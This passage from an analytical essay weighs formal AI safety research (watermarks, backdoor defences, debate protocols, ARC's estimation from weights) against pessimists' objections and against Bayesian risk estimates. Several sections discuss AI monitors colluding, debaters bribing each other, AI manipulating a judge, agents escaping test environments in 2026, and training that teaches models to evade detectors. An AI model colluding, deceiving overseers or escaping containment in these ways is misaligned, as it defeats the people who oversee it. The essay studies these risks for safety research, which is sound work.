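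He also makes a rough estimate of how many problems will appear late. If deception of the developers appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, then about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it does. This argument has become more encouraging since he made it. Researchers can already get models to scheme in experiments, as Aaronson mentioned in 2025, so by the same reasoning about half of the problems may have begun to appear in systems that can't kill everyone. More may appear before any system can. But the estimate starts from a guess about deception, so neither side should rely on it much.

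Formal work has the strongest claim to be relevant when an AI system may be trying to defeat the checks on it. Most tests assume that the system isn't trying to beat them, whereas a cryptographic proof assumes that someone is. In one of the debate protocols, the honest player wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, which is very close to what pessimists say is missing.

However, the guarantee holds only inside the game, and a capable AI might look for a way around it, such as manipulating the judge. MIRI's essay compares such manipulation to showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who could read the whole plan and still not understand why cold air comes out. Similarly, people know so little about how their own minds work that they might not understand why an argument had persuaded them.

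The two debaters could also cooperate. Debate relies on each AI wanting to expose the other's mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines that an AI that secretly wants staples designs a machine, and another that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer could offer the checker half of the universe for approving it. If AI systems can make and keep such deals, adding another AI doesn't protect anyone.

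Barak has a good answer to this for current models. He writes that a professor with twin brothers in his class would be unwise to let one supervise the other's exam, yet companies regularly have one copy of a model monitor another. This works because a model mostly does the task in its prompt, so a copy told to report on another copy's work will mostly do so. Developers can also run several monitors with different prompts. If each monitor misses a bad action 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, three monitors will all miss it once in 1,000 times. If the monitors collude, however, using 100 of them is no better than using one.

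He also describes two developments that would change his mind. The first is behaviour that makes sense only if a model has the same long-term goals whether it is doing a job or monitoring one. The second is companies replacing many separate copies of an AI, each of which sees a limited amount, with a single system that sees everything and talks to everyone. He thinks developers should watch for that behaviour and avoid moving to a single system.

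The break-outs of 2026 don't settle this, because the agents coordinated in ways their developers didn't want, but on tasks that people had set. Agents that work together on a shared task are less alarming than a monitor that covers up for the agent it is supposed to watch. Barak takes some comfort from people detecting such incidents, though nobody can count the undetected ones.

His wider reply to the lack of a second try is to keep working on real systems. He advises safety researchers to choose jobs in which they can make a measurable difference within about a year, because the future beyond that is too uncertain. In 2026, he also wrote that no existing model could cause human extinction, through misalignment or misuse. If so, developers have had many tries at problems they could survive. Yudkowsky wouldn't deny that, but the two disagree about whether the last survivable failure will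 resemble the first unsurvivable one closely enough for its lessons to apply, and no theorem from the four cases addresses that question.

Unlike Barak's monitors, ARC's approach doesn't depend on the network behaving honestly, because it calculates its estimate from the network's weights. Its weak point is the catastrophe detector. ARC would train the model to avoid setting the detector off, and Yudkowsky warns that training against any detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A very good estimate of how often the detector goes off could make this worse, since it would help training find the remaining ways to avoid setting it off.

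### Getting a remedy used

Even if one company learned to build a safe AI, others could still build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky expects about five more groups to be capable of destroying the world within two years of the first. He compares an AI that is merely harmless to a sponge, which wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. A theorem about one company's model has the same limitation unless the other companies also use the theorem.

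A company could also know how to make its AI safe but not take the time to do it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people could still fail at it in obvious ways. For example, a leading company might skip the last few months of safety work because a competitor is about to overtake it. More mathematics wouldn't prevent that, although a faster method might shorten the safety work.

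*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, an essay from late 2025, uses the adoption problem to argue against solving some problems at all. A legible problem is one that company leaders and governments can recognise. They are unlikely to allow an AI to be released while such a problem remains open, but they may well allow one to be released with problems they can't see or understand. Solving the legible problems therefore leads to an earlier release with the illegible ones still unsolved, so the work has little value and may do harm. This criticism seems to apply especially to formal subproblems, because a precise statement makes a problem easier to recognise and a proof makes it easy to declare solved.

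The argument depends on leaders waiting for solutions. Everyone could see that students would cheat with ChatGPT, but OpenAI released it without waiting for Aaronson's watermark, so the watermark can't have brought the release forward. If leaders treat more serious problems the same way, solving legible problems is useful after all, but only if someone can persuade them to use the solutions.

Barak distrusts any argument for making things worse now so that they will be better later, because he thinks people who try this usually only make things worse. He admits that he is biased, as a member of OpenAI's alignment team. He also says that safety researchers there don't feel powerless and that staff across the company have heard the recent warnings, but he doesn't expect outsiders to believe this until they see results. OpenAI's record on watermarking gives outsiders some reason to wait for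 them.

Some critics would rather slow AI down than rely on companies to adopt better methods. Stephen Casper, who opposes alignment research, told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he supports pausing AI. Soares agrees that sufficiently good global coordination would solve the problem, but in 2022 he thought the world was nowhere near it. He also pointed out that the officials in charge would have to tell real solutions from bad ones. Formal work could help somewhat with this, because a regulator without expertise in machine learning can still require a company to meet a precise standard and have independent experts check the proof. The specification gap would remain, and the regulator would need advice on whether the standard was the right one.

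### How researchers choose their problems

Even if all the technical objections failed, critics would still have a reason to discount the solved problems, because researchers tend to choose problems they can solve. Yudkowsky says that almost everyone in the field is there to tackle problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park and looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is.

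Aaronson was open about choosing watermarking in roughly this way, by looking for a problem that suited theorists. That was a sensible way for a newcomer to the field to find useful work. But a problem chosen this way is more likely to be solvable than one chosen without that criterion, so solving it gives little evidence about the problems that don't suit theorists. The critics are right about this, and it weakens premise 2 of the optimistic inference, the step from the solved problems to AI safety as a whole.

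The four cases fit the selection argument fairly well. Watermarking has come closest to practical use and is already in a product. Debate and ARC's work started from more central worries, and both remain much further from use. But four cases aren't many, and watermarking might be ahead simply because it is useful to someone today.

The selection argument removes one reason to think the neglected problems are easy, but it doesn't show that they are especially hard. Soares thinks the central problem is "normally hard" and that very little effort goes into it, and he sums up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes a similar but more optimistic view. It calls supervising superhuman AI a solvable machine learning problem that researchers can study as models improve, but says they aren't on track to solve it.

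Critics could make a selection error too. If they stop treating a problem as central once someone solves it, no amount of progress can count against their view. Soares guards against this by saying in advance which research he would count. One example is John Wentworth's idea that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so people might be able to find them even in an alien mind. Another is research into how neural networks work internally, if it becomes good enough to keep working after a jump in ability and to let people use what they find to aim the AI. He also includes some theoretical work by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, though he expected that kind of research to take a century at the previous decade's pace.

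His choices show that the line between central and peripheral work doesn't run between mathematics and experiment, since he accepts some of both. He asks whether a project would help people aim a very capable AI if it succeeded completely. A perfect watermark wouldn't, and nor would a perfect way of hiding backdoors. A complete version of ARC's plan would help a good deal, because it would let developers find and train away failures they had never observed. A complete version of debate might too, at least for work that people can judge step by step. None of the four has fully dealt with any of the difficulties so far:

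| Case | Specification | Generalisation | Opposition | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | Untouched: they identify a text's source, not whether the AI behaves well | Untouched: they don't affect what the AI does in new situations | Untouched: an AI that controls its own software can leave the mark out | Partly addressed: Google uses a similar method, but OpenAI doesn't |
| Backdoors | Untouched: cleaning a model requires knowing the form of the right answers | Partly addressed: some defences work on a single unusual input, if the trigger is random | Partly addressed: the proofs assume a clever attacker, but some show that the attacker wins | Untouched: the proven defences don't yet suit realistic models |
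| Debate | Partly addressed: human judgement replaces a definition, but people make consistent mistakes | Partly addressed: training can continue during use, if early errors are survivable | Partly addressed: honest players can beat stronger liars, unless the AIs collude or manipulate the judge | Untouched: the theorems don't change companies' incentives |
| Explanation from weights | Untouched: a separate detector has to define catastrophe | Partly addressed: it can estimate some failures too rare to sample, but only in random networks | Partly addressed: it doesn't rely on the AI's honesty, but the AI might fool the detector | Untouched: the explanation might cost as much computing as the training |

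## Whether the tools carry over to harder problems

The better defence of formal work is that solving a small problem produces definitions and methods that researchers can use on a larger one, even though nobody expects the solution itself, such as a watermark, to keep a superintelligence honest. People who make this argument are usually thinking of cryptography, where definitions from the early 1980s shaped security software that people now use every day.

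This reply to the critics is hard to test, since almost any piece of mathematics might turn out to be useful someday. To make it testable, we will say that a tool, such as a definition, technique or protocol, transfers if someone has used it to make progress on a more important problem than the one it was made for. An analogy between the two problems isn't enough, and neither is a plan to use the tool one day.

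Some results clearly don't carry over to harder problems. In 2024, Mike Winer was a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he spent much of his time on the theory of neural networks. He wanted work that felt a little like alignment research but still produced academic papers. In *AI chased me from academia*, Winer (2026) admits that those papers "aren't any use for alignment". But he did learn the basics of a field that matters to his present work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

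### The record so far

Within theory, tools move around all the time:

| Tool | Made for | Later used for |
|---|---|---|
| The distinguisher game | Encryption and pseudorandom functions | Hidden backdoors, then watermarks |
| Interactive proofs | Questions in complexity theory | Debate |
| Self-correction | Getting right answers from faulty programs | Cleaning models that may have backdoors |
| Small circuits that call functions nobody fully understands | Privacy and fairness | Prover-estimator debate |
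| Pseudorandom codes | Text watermarks | Image watermarks |

The small circuits are a good example of this. Theorists who study privacy and fairness often analyse a simple calculation that relies on complicated parts they can't look inside. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same model for debate, where the complicated part is human judgement. UK AISI now asks whether this model would also change the results about backdoors. Most encryption needs large circuits, so a network whose top-level reasoning is simple might not have room to hide a backdoor there, though nobody has shown this yet.

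The reply to the critics is that solving small safety problems helps with large ones. Most of the tools in the table came from established computer science, so they show that theory is useful in AI safety, which is a different claim. Only pseudorandom codes began with a safety problem, and they went from marking text to marking images, which isn't obviously more important. Researchers applied the distinguisher game to backdoors in 2022 and to watermarks in 2023, so within AI safety it has moved from the more dangerous problem to the less dangerous one.

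Researchers have moved to harder problems more often than theorems have carried over to them. Christ and Gunn worked on watermarks and then found the flaw that made the cosine backdoor's key worthless. Theorists new to debate found and fixed the error in the prover-estimator theorem. This supports a weaker version of the reply, that small problems train people who later work on larger ones.

Cryptography has also helped with a question closer to the central difficulty. ARC wants to use the record of a model's training to explain what the model does, but that record is enormous. Neyman asked whether a developer could always compute a short digest of it that would be just as useful. Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on the RSA encryption method.

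In his example, the training record is a very long number x, and N is the product of two large primes, p and q. To get the "model", you raise a fixed number to the power x, divide by N and keep the remainder. Anyone who has x can do the same calculation for other starting numbers. They could also do it with a much shorter digest of x, the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). If N is 33, for instance, they would divide by 20, so 7 could replace 1,000,007. But nobody knows how to find this digest, or any other short one that works, without factoring N.

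If factoring is hard, a useful digest can therefore exist even when nobody can compute it. This counts against a positive answer to the most general version of Neyman's question, but it is little evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't resemble RSA.

There is much less evidence from deployed systems. Google's SynthID is the strongest case, but it applies a watermarking method to watermarking, so it shows adoption rather than transfer to a harder problem. A better example comes from research that didn't depend on theorems. When UK AISI began studying AI control, which aims to prevent damage even from a model that tries to cause it, no developer had such defences in place, so researchers had to simulate them in games between a defending team and an attacking team. Irving reports in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that review a model's actions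 without delaying them. He doesn't claim that the games led to the monitors, but a similar idea has at least reached real products.

There seems to be no such example for the theorems about backdoors, debate or estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. UK AISI's alignment team sensibly says in its research agenda that theoretical protocols "are not useful unless efficient implementations can be found".

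No tool has yet carried over to aligning very capable systems. Theory does not deserve particular blame for this, because nobody has aligned such a system by any method. But without an example, the reply depends heavily on what happened in cryptography.

### How well the cryptography precedent holds up

Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 definition of message privacy, known as semantic security, carried over easily to other problems. Theorists reused its basic approach for digital signatures, message authentication and much else, and some of that work ended up in web browsers.

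The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes think people have drawn the wrong lesson from this success. Their *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) reviews fifteen years of their papers about security proofs that guaranteed less than claimed. One of their clearest examples is Bluetooth.

When two Bluetooth devices connect, each sends the other a point on a curve, given by two coordinates, x and y. Each device combines the point it receives with its own secret number, and both should arrive at the same key. In one common mode, each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the two numbers match, which is supposed to reveal any tampering.

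In 2009, the cryptographer Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this method was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation. The six-digit number depended only on the x coordinates, so an attacker sitting between the devices could change both y coordinates to zero and the displays would still match. If both secret numbers were even, which has a 25% chance, the devices would agree on a key of zero, which the attacker would know.

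Lindell's proof applied to a slightly different version of Bluetooth from the one in people's phones. He treated each point as a single object, so the six-digit number depended on the whole point, and the displays would almost certainly have differed.

Other proofs are correct but guarantee very little. It is a famous theorem that anyone who could solve the Learning With Errors problem, which many new encryption schemes rely on, could also solve a lattice problem that experts believe is hard. Koblitz and Menezes cite a calculation that, for one reasonable choice of sizes, solving the lattice problem this way would take 2<sup>504</sup> times as long as solving Learning With Errors. Trying every possible 128-bit key takes only 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Even if someone could solve Learning With Errors in a second, the theorem wouldn't give anyone a practical way to solve the lattice problem.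 The cosine backdoor depends on a variant of Learning With Errors, and anyone who relied on the backdoor would have to do a similar calculation.

Mistakes can transfer along with tools. The security proof for a signature scheme called XMSS-T used an assumption that was almost certainly false. The SPHINCS+ scheme built on XMSS-T, so its security theorem was too strong until later work corrected it.

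Koblitz and Menezes accept that a security proof can rule out whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest, and that an obstacle in a proof sometimes points to a real weakness. They object to the confidence of Victor Shoup, who wrote two decades earlier that a proof of this kind rules out every shortcut, including ones nobody has imagined. "History has proved him wrong", they reply, "again and again". They don't want cryptographers to stop proving things, but they would drop the phrase "provable security".

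Koblitz and Menezes also criticize the definitions, the part of the precedent that transferred best. *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011) reports surprising uncertainty about the right definitions even for digital signatures and ordinary encryption. Oded Goldreich, one of the inventors of pseudorandom functions, objected to their papers and accused them of not believing in scientific progress, a charge they deny.

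This criticism weakens the precedent but does not refute it. Definitions from the 1980s did help people build better systems, alongside decades of attacks by researchers who ignored the proofs and studied the actual devices. If theory carries over to AI safety in the same way, it will need just as many people trying to break the results.

### Which advantages AI safety shares

Encryption was a favourable case because it had a clear adversary, anyone without the key, and a goal that turned out to be definable. People also wanted private messages, whether or not they cared about proofs.

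People who adopted cryptography often didn't care whether it came with a security proof. Koblitz and Menezes recall that when the US National Security Agency proposed a standard for digital signatures in the 1990s, a scheme had to be efficient but didn't need a security proof. Proofs spread partly because they came with products people already wanted. A watermark also has a clear adversary and a definable goal, but many people whose text it marks would rather not have it.

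It's less clear who the adversary is in alignment. UK AISI has published statements from two of the Alignment Project's advisers, who support provable guarantees for different reasons. Goldwasser says AI is an attractive target for adversarial attacks, which suggests she means human attackers. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, says guarantees suit problems where the solution must withstand "optimization pressure". Training selects for whatever earns a high score, so it may find a loophole in the scoring as reliably as an attacker would, without anyone intending harm.

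Goldwasser's attackers are familiar to cryptographers. Lincoln's version is closer to the central difficulty, and it's a good argument for worst-case thinking. But a cryptographer can give honest users a key and keep it from the attacker. That separation may not exist when the possible adversary is the AI that people want to use.

Cryptographers also design the schemes they analyse, so if a proof won't go through, they can change the scheme. AI developers train a network and then try to find out what it does. Watermarking avoids this problem because it is added around the network. Debate avoids part of it, since theorists write the rules, although training produces the players. ARC faces it directly. The precedent is therefore much more encouraging about the parts of AI safety that people design, such as protocols and the software used to contain a model, than about the goals a network learns.

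### Who is betting on transfer

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied and 60 received grants, an average of about £450,000 each if the whole fund went to them. For comparison, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. ARIA, a British research agency, was putting £59 million into a separate programme called Safeguarded AI.

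The projects include economics and cognitive science as well as mathematics. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules that give people good incentives. Economists in this field normally assume that they can't control what people remember. Developers can build an AI to forget things, so Bergemann and Morris will study whether that offers a new way to shape its behaviour. It's too early to know whether mechanism design will work on AI.

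The funding may not continue at the same rate. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* called another such programme unlikely that year, though the institute still expected to run other academic grants.

Irving, who led much of this work, has left UK AISI to start a non-profit that will pursue several approaches to alignment at once. He explains that there isn't "any single bet that is all that likely to work". That is a reason to fund many projects, but also not to expect much from any one of them.

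Aaronson's group in Austin has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He wants it to be a "theory consulting shop" where alignment researchers can bring their problems to people with the right mathematical training. In 2025 he advertised for students and postdocs, and also asked for problems to work on. A group like his would have less need to look for problems if small ones naturally led to larger ones.

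ARC is making a more concentrated bet. Winer first visited in 2023 and worked on approximating a quantity called the permanent for certain random matrices. He embarrassed himself trying to explain what this had to do with AI safety. By the end of a longer visit in 2025, he and several colleagues could explain ARC's agenda to outsiders, although he still didn't understand all of it. That December, he decided to leave Princeton and join ARC full-time. He now uses methods from physics there, such as tensor networks and the replica trick, which help simplify calculations about very large systems.

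Early in the 2025 visit, Winer listed what ARC would have to achieve, guessed the probability of each step and multiplied them to get 8.5%. He asks readers to treat this as an order-of-magnitude estimate at most, but his colleagues' estimates weren't much higher. He took the job because a chance of that size to protect everyone on Earth seemed well worth a career. He and his colleagues can think transfer is likely enough to be worth working on while still expecting it to fail.

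### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, a theorist's main contribution was to prove things that few other people could. In August 2026, Aaronson noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. By mid-September, he said that longstanding open problems, some major and some minor, were being solved daily in the areas he knows best. He doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

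Individual results call for some caution. Aaronson had to correct his September list after a reader pointed out that the result in one paper was found without AI. The most famous case, a solution to one version of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, involved both people and AI systems, and the people disagree about who deserves the credit. But the overall trend doesn't depend on any single case.

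None of the results on his list concerns AI safety. They could still change safety theory, because a field where proofs are easy to produce will be limited by something else, most likely the supply of good statements to prove. Nobody seems to have made this argument about safety theory at length, though Aaronson's search for problems in 2025 already suggested it.

UK AISI's list of open problems shows what the change might look like. Some of the problems could be given to an AI system now. One is to prove that no fast procedure can build the estimator in prover-estimator debate, or to find a procedure that does. Another is to find a natural class of functions that a defender can efficiently protect against backdoors even though no efficient algorithm can learn it. An AI system might settle either problem soon. But the list also includes the question of which formal definitions of honesty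 might be useful, and nobody can answer that with a proof alone.

UK AISI's first attempt at a definition is roughly that an AI is honest if no short calculation, using functions like those available to the AI, does much better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. If a quick check could pick out 200 of the 300, the AI could have run the check itself and done better, so it wasn't giving its best guess.

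This definition of honesty is appealing, but an AI that lied every time might satisfy it, because it would have no right answers to tell apart from the wrong ones. A better version could easily exclude this case, but it is harder to know when to stop looking for others like it. People could use a machine to derive a hundred consequences of the definition and still not know whether it captures what they mean by honesty.

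AI systems could also help search for objects that satisfy a definition but defeat its purpose. That search is partly mathematical, and AI systems are getting very good at mathematical tasks. The Bluetooth attack was simple, yet it took nine years to appear. If a machine could find flaws like that in an afternoon, definitions would improve much faster than they did in cryptography.

There are several reasons to doubt that statements are now the main limit. Some commenters on Aaronson's blog deny that AI has solved anything important, and say that mathematicians merely found a few proofs in piles of machine-made rubbish. Aaronson reports that a leading algebraic geometer laughed at this claim, which is hard to reconcile with what AI systems had done by September.

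A more serious objection is that understanding is scarcer than either proofs or statements. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter defending the values of their profession. Aaronson, who endorsed the letter, wants human understanding to stay at the centre of research, partly because he worries about misaligned AI. The Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long, and he thinks probably nobody has read and understood it yet.

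Proof-checking software reduces the need to trust such a proof, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. For example, the software would have accepted a correct proof about Lindell's version of Bluetooth.

Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, worries that even when AI speeds up most research, its strategic and conceptual work may remain "slop" that only looks good. People would then make the most progress on problems they had already set out clearly. On that view, it's worth stating problems well now so that machines can work on them later. This is the best argument for formal safety research once proofs take little effort to produce.

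Easily produced proofs nevertheless weaken the original reply to the critics. If a machine can solve almost any well-posed problem, a growing number of solved safety problems will mostly show which ones were easy to state. A definition that held up under criticism and also applied to a trained model would be stronger evidence that the tools carry over. So far, no person or AI system has found such a definition for the behaviour that pessimists care about most.

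Ordinary software security may benefit sooner. A post on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, suggested that formal verification could help AI safety by checking theorems about safety and by hardening the computer systems that safety depends on. Hardening test environments looks especially promising after AI systems broke out of them in 2026. People design these environments and can define an escape fairly precisely, and AI companies have an obvious reason to want them secure. The proofs would be long and tedious, but that matters less if a machine writes them. They would cover only the escape routes in the specification, so they wouldn't stop an AI from persuading a supervisor to let it out.

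## How far a solved problem should move a risk estimate

News that theorists have solved a safety problem could lower a risk estimate in two ways. It could be evidence that making AI safe is easier than pessimists fear, or the solution itself could remove some of the danger. Either effect can occur without the other. A woman who runs up five flights of stairs without getting out of breath learns that her heart is probably healthy, but one climb does little to make it healthier. A pill might protect her heart without her learning anything about its condition.

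Nobody has measured the quantities that either calculation needs. Every probability in the examples is invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

### A solution as evidence

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, at 10%. The odds of catastrophe are then 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, she should respond to news as follows:

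new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the news if it isn't).

The likelihood ratio is the chance that theorists would solve a problem in a doomed world divided by the chance that they would solve it in a safe one. Suppose those chances are 90% and 95%. The ratio is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and a solution lowers a 10% risk estimate to about 9.5%. If the chances were 30% and 80%, the ratio would be 0.375 and the estimate would fall to about 4%.

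So the size of the change depends on how much harder the problem would have been to solve in a world where AI is going to kill everyone. The chance of inventing a good watermark probably doesn't differ much between that world and a safer one. A proof that people can supervise systems much smarter than themselves would be a better test. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that nobody can yet prove such supervision would work reliably, even in a toy setting. A proof in a toy setting would be significant evidence, although the setting might leave out whatever goes wrong in practice.

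The likelihood ratio also depends on how theorists choose their problems. Suppose they can solve 60% of safety problems in a safe world and 20% in a doomed one. If a theorist picks a problem at random and solves it, a 10% estimate of doom falls to about 3.6%. But if she tries up to 20 problems until she solves one, she has a 98.8% chance of succeeding even in the doomed world. Hearing only that she succeeded should lower the estimate from 10% to 9.9%.

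Her failures would be more informative. If she failed on two problems and solved the third, that record is about 33% more likely in the doomed world, and the estimate should rise to about 13%. Readers usually see only the theorem, not the two failures.

| What the theorist did | Chance of success if doomed | Chance of success if safe | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
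| Tried a problem that was easy in either world | 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Tried a problem that was a real test | 30% | 80% | 4% | 28% |
| Tried up to 20 problems until one worked | 98.8% | Almost 100% | 9.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last column shows how much a failure should raise the risk estimate if a success would lower it. Someone who starts at 10% might give theorists a 75% chance of solving the real test if they try properly. If their success would lower her estimate to 4%, their failure has to raise it to 28%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%. Otherwise, she could make herself more optimistic just by planning to run the test.

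Adding up successes can also mislead. Four real tests, each with a ratio of 0.375, would lower the estimate from 10% to about 0.2%, but only if each ratio still held after the earlier successes. If the same ideas solved the problems, the later successes would be much less surprising. Work on watermarks and work on backdoors, for example, both use the distinguisher game from cryptography.

### A solution as a cause

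The causal calculation is simpler:

relative cut in risk = share of the risk on that route × part of it removed × chance that people use the solution.

Suppose that 5% of the total risk comes from people passing off machine-written text as human, that a good watermark would remove half of that share, and that there is a 40% chance companies will use one widely enough. The relative reduction in total risk is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. An estimate of 10% would fall to 9.9%, and Aaronson's 2023 estimate of 2% would fall to 1.98%. The reduction may be even smaller, since a determined opponent can often remove a watermark.

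A small reduction in risk can still matter a great deal. If the 10% were entirely a risk of extinction, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points would save, on average, about eight million of the eight billion people alive today.

Solving a more central problem would lower the risk estimate much more. If 60% of the risk came from AI systems whose work people can't check, and an oversight method would remove half of that share when used, a 40% chance of use would cut the total risk by 12%. A 90% chance would cut it by 27%, even if the mathematics didn't improve.

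The formula assumes that reducing the danger on one route doesn't increase it on another. A propagandist who can't use a watermarked model may switch to an unmarked one. The formula also assumes that the solution doesn't encourage companies to release more dangerous systems sooner. In the watermark example, an earlier release that increased the rest of the risk by slightly more than 1% would cancel the benefit.

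A forecaster can also count the same benefit twice. If her 10% estimate already included a 40% chance that companies would use watermarks, she shouldn't subtract another 1% just because someone has proved a watermark secure. She should change her estimate only if the proof makes companies more likely to use watermarks, or the watermark more effective, than she expected.

### Bounds on human–AI agreement

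Some theorists have proved that parts of alignment are hard or impossible, and these results should be weighed the same way as solutions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree about what is good.

In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, have M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of the D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and different information. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for each objective, their expected scores differ by at most ε. They can miss this target with a small probability, δ.

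Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and don't try to deceive one another. He proves that, even so, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which they must exchange at least on the order of

M × N<sup>2</sup> × log(1/ε)

bits. He concludes that trying to give an AI "all human values" is inherently intractable.

The formula itself gives a less frightening figure. With one person, one AI, a million objectives and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 27 million bits, ignoring constant factors, which is roughly the size of a photo on a phone. A person making one yes-or-no judgement every ten seconds would need more than eight years without a break to supply all of it. But some of it could come from existing text, as a reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's plain-language account, suggested. Nayebi replied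 that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader accepted that, but put the data used to train a large model at about 10<sup>15</sup> bits and pointed out that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

The task becomes impossible only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example because every state of the world needs its own. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible states. But people usually judge many states at once. An objection to murder, for example, covers an enormous number of them.

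Nayebi also gives bounds that grow with the number of states itself. One covers methods in which each message can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first build a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way. Another covers agents with limited computing power who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two of them disagree only about something that happens once in 500 million cases, they need around 500 million samples to notice. A difference that small hardly changes an average score, so it matters for safety mainly when the rare case is a disaster. Nayebi's framework can cover such cases, and he advises developers to concentrate on them instead of checking every state equally.

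He calculates that two agents with limited computing power and one objective might need a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros steps to agree, even if scores of 0.3 and 0.7 count as agreement. But this figure is an upper bound for one method, which also has to make the agents' conversation hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners. It doesn't show that every method is that slow, and people often reach agreement this loose.

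### Perfect agents and the worst possible problem

Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for perfect agents, it can only be harder for real ones. That would follow if real agents faced the same problem, but his theorem gives perfect agents the worst possible objectives. Real people and AI systems are much worse at reasoning, but they may also have a much easier problem to solve.

In computer science, methods that are slow in the worst case often work well in practice. Companies have used the simplex method for decades to plan production and deliveries. It can take about 2<sup>50</sup> steps on a specially constructed problem with 50 variables, but it usually finishes quickly on the problems companies have. Anyone who had read only the worst-case theorem would have wrongly advised them against using it.

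The same caution applies to *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters on a language model's prompts and answers face serious computational barriers.

Worst cases matter more when someone is looking for them. A capable AI might search for a situation its overseers can't check, whereas nobody tries to make a delivery schedule hard to compute. Irving described two possible worlds in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a safety method has to work even in the worst case. In "Basinland", alignment is still hard, but a system that starts close enough to good behaviour can be guided the rest of the way, and several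 imperfect methods can combine into a good one.

A worst-case impossibility theorem is bad news in Adversaria but may hardly matter in Basinland. Irving doesn't know which world we live in, and thinks it may depend on how people train and use AI. He would like researchers to find questions whose answers would reveal which it is, such as which kinds of training produce good behaviour that lasts and which produce good behaviour that breaks easily. Answering this could move a risk estimate more than proving another theorem that applies only if we live in Adversaria.

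### Must the same person be alarmed?

Someone who is cheered by solutions has to apply the same rule to impossibility theorems, though she doesn't have to find every one equally alarming. If theorists could probably have proved Nayebi's bound whether or not a catastrophe was coming, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, as the watermark's was. Theorists also choose which impossibilities to prove, so a pessimist who dismisses watermarks because someone went looking for a solvable problem can't treat a barrier chosen the same way as strong confirmation.

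An impossibility theorem should alarm a reader if it rules out the approach that had made her more optimistic. If she lowered her risk estimate because she expected debate to let people supervise superhuman AI, a proof that no debate protocol could work on realistic questions should at least undo that reduction, and probably raise the estimate above where it started.

Solutions and impossibility theorems are less symmetrical in how they change the risk itself. A solution can remove danger, but an impossibility theorem usually doesn't add any, because the method would have failed anyway. The theorem may even help by stopping people from relying on that method. Irving says that evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would be useful to governments deciding how much time to allow. Impossibility theorems create danger mainly when the proof also shows how to do something harmful, such as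 hide a backdoor.

Nayebi says his bounds justify "cautious optimism", provided that people choose a small number of objectives. He has proposed a set meant to make an AI corrigible, or willing to let people correct it and switch it off, which is a problem MIRI failed to solve. Nayebi ranks five objectives strictly, instead of giving the AI points for both its task and its off-switch. They are, in order: defer to people, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Success at the task therefore can't make up for a broken switch.

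He proves that an AI that follows this ranking well is corrigible, and he bounds how often mistakes in planning or learning could cause failure. He also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible AI, whether it will ever do something catastrophic. This is a worst-case result about unlimited time, and he shows that checks over a short period can be efficient.

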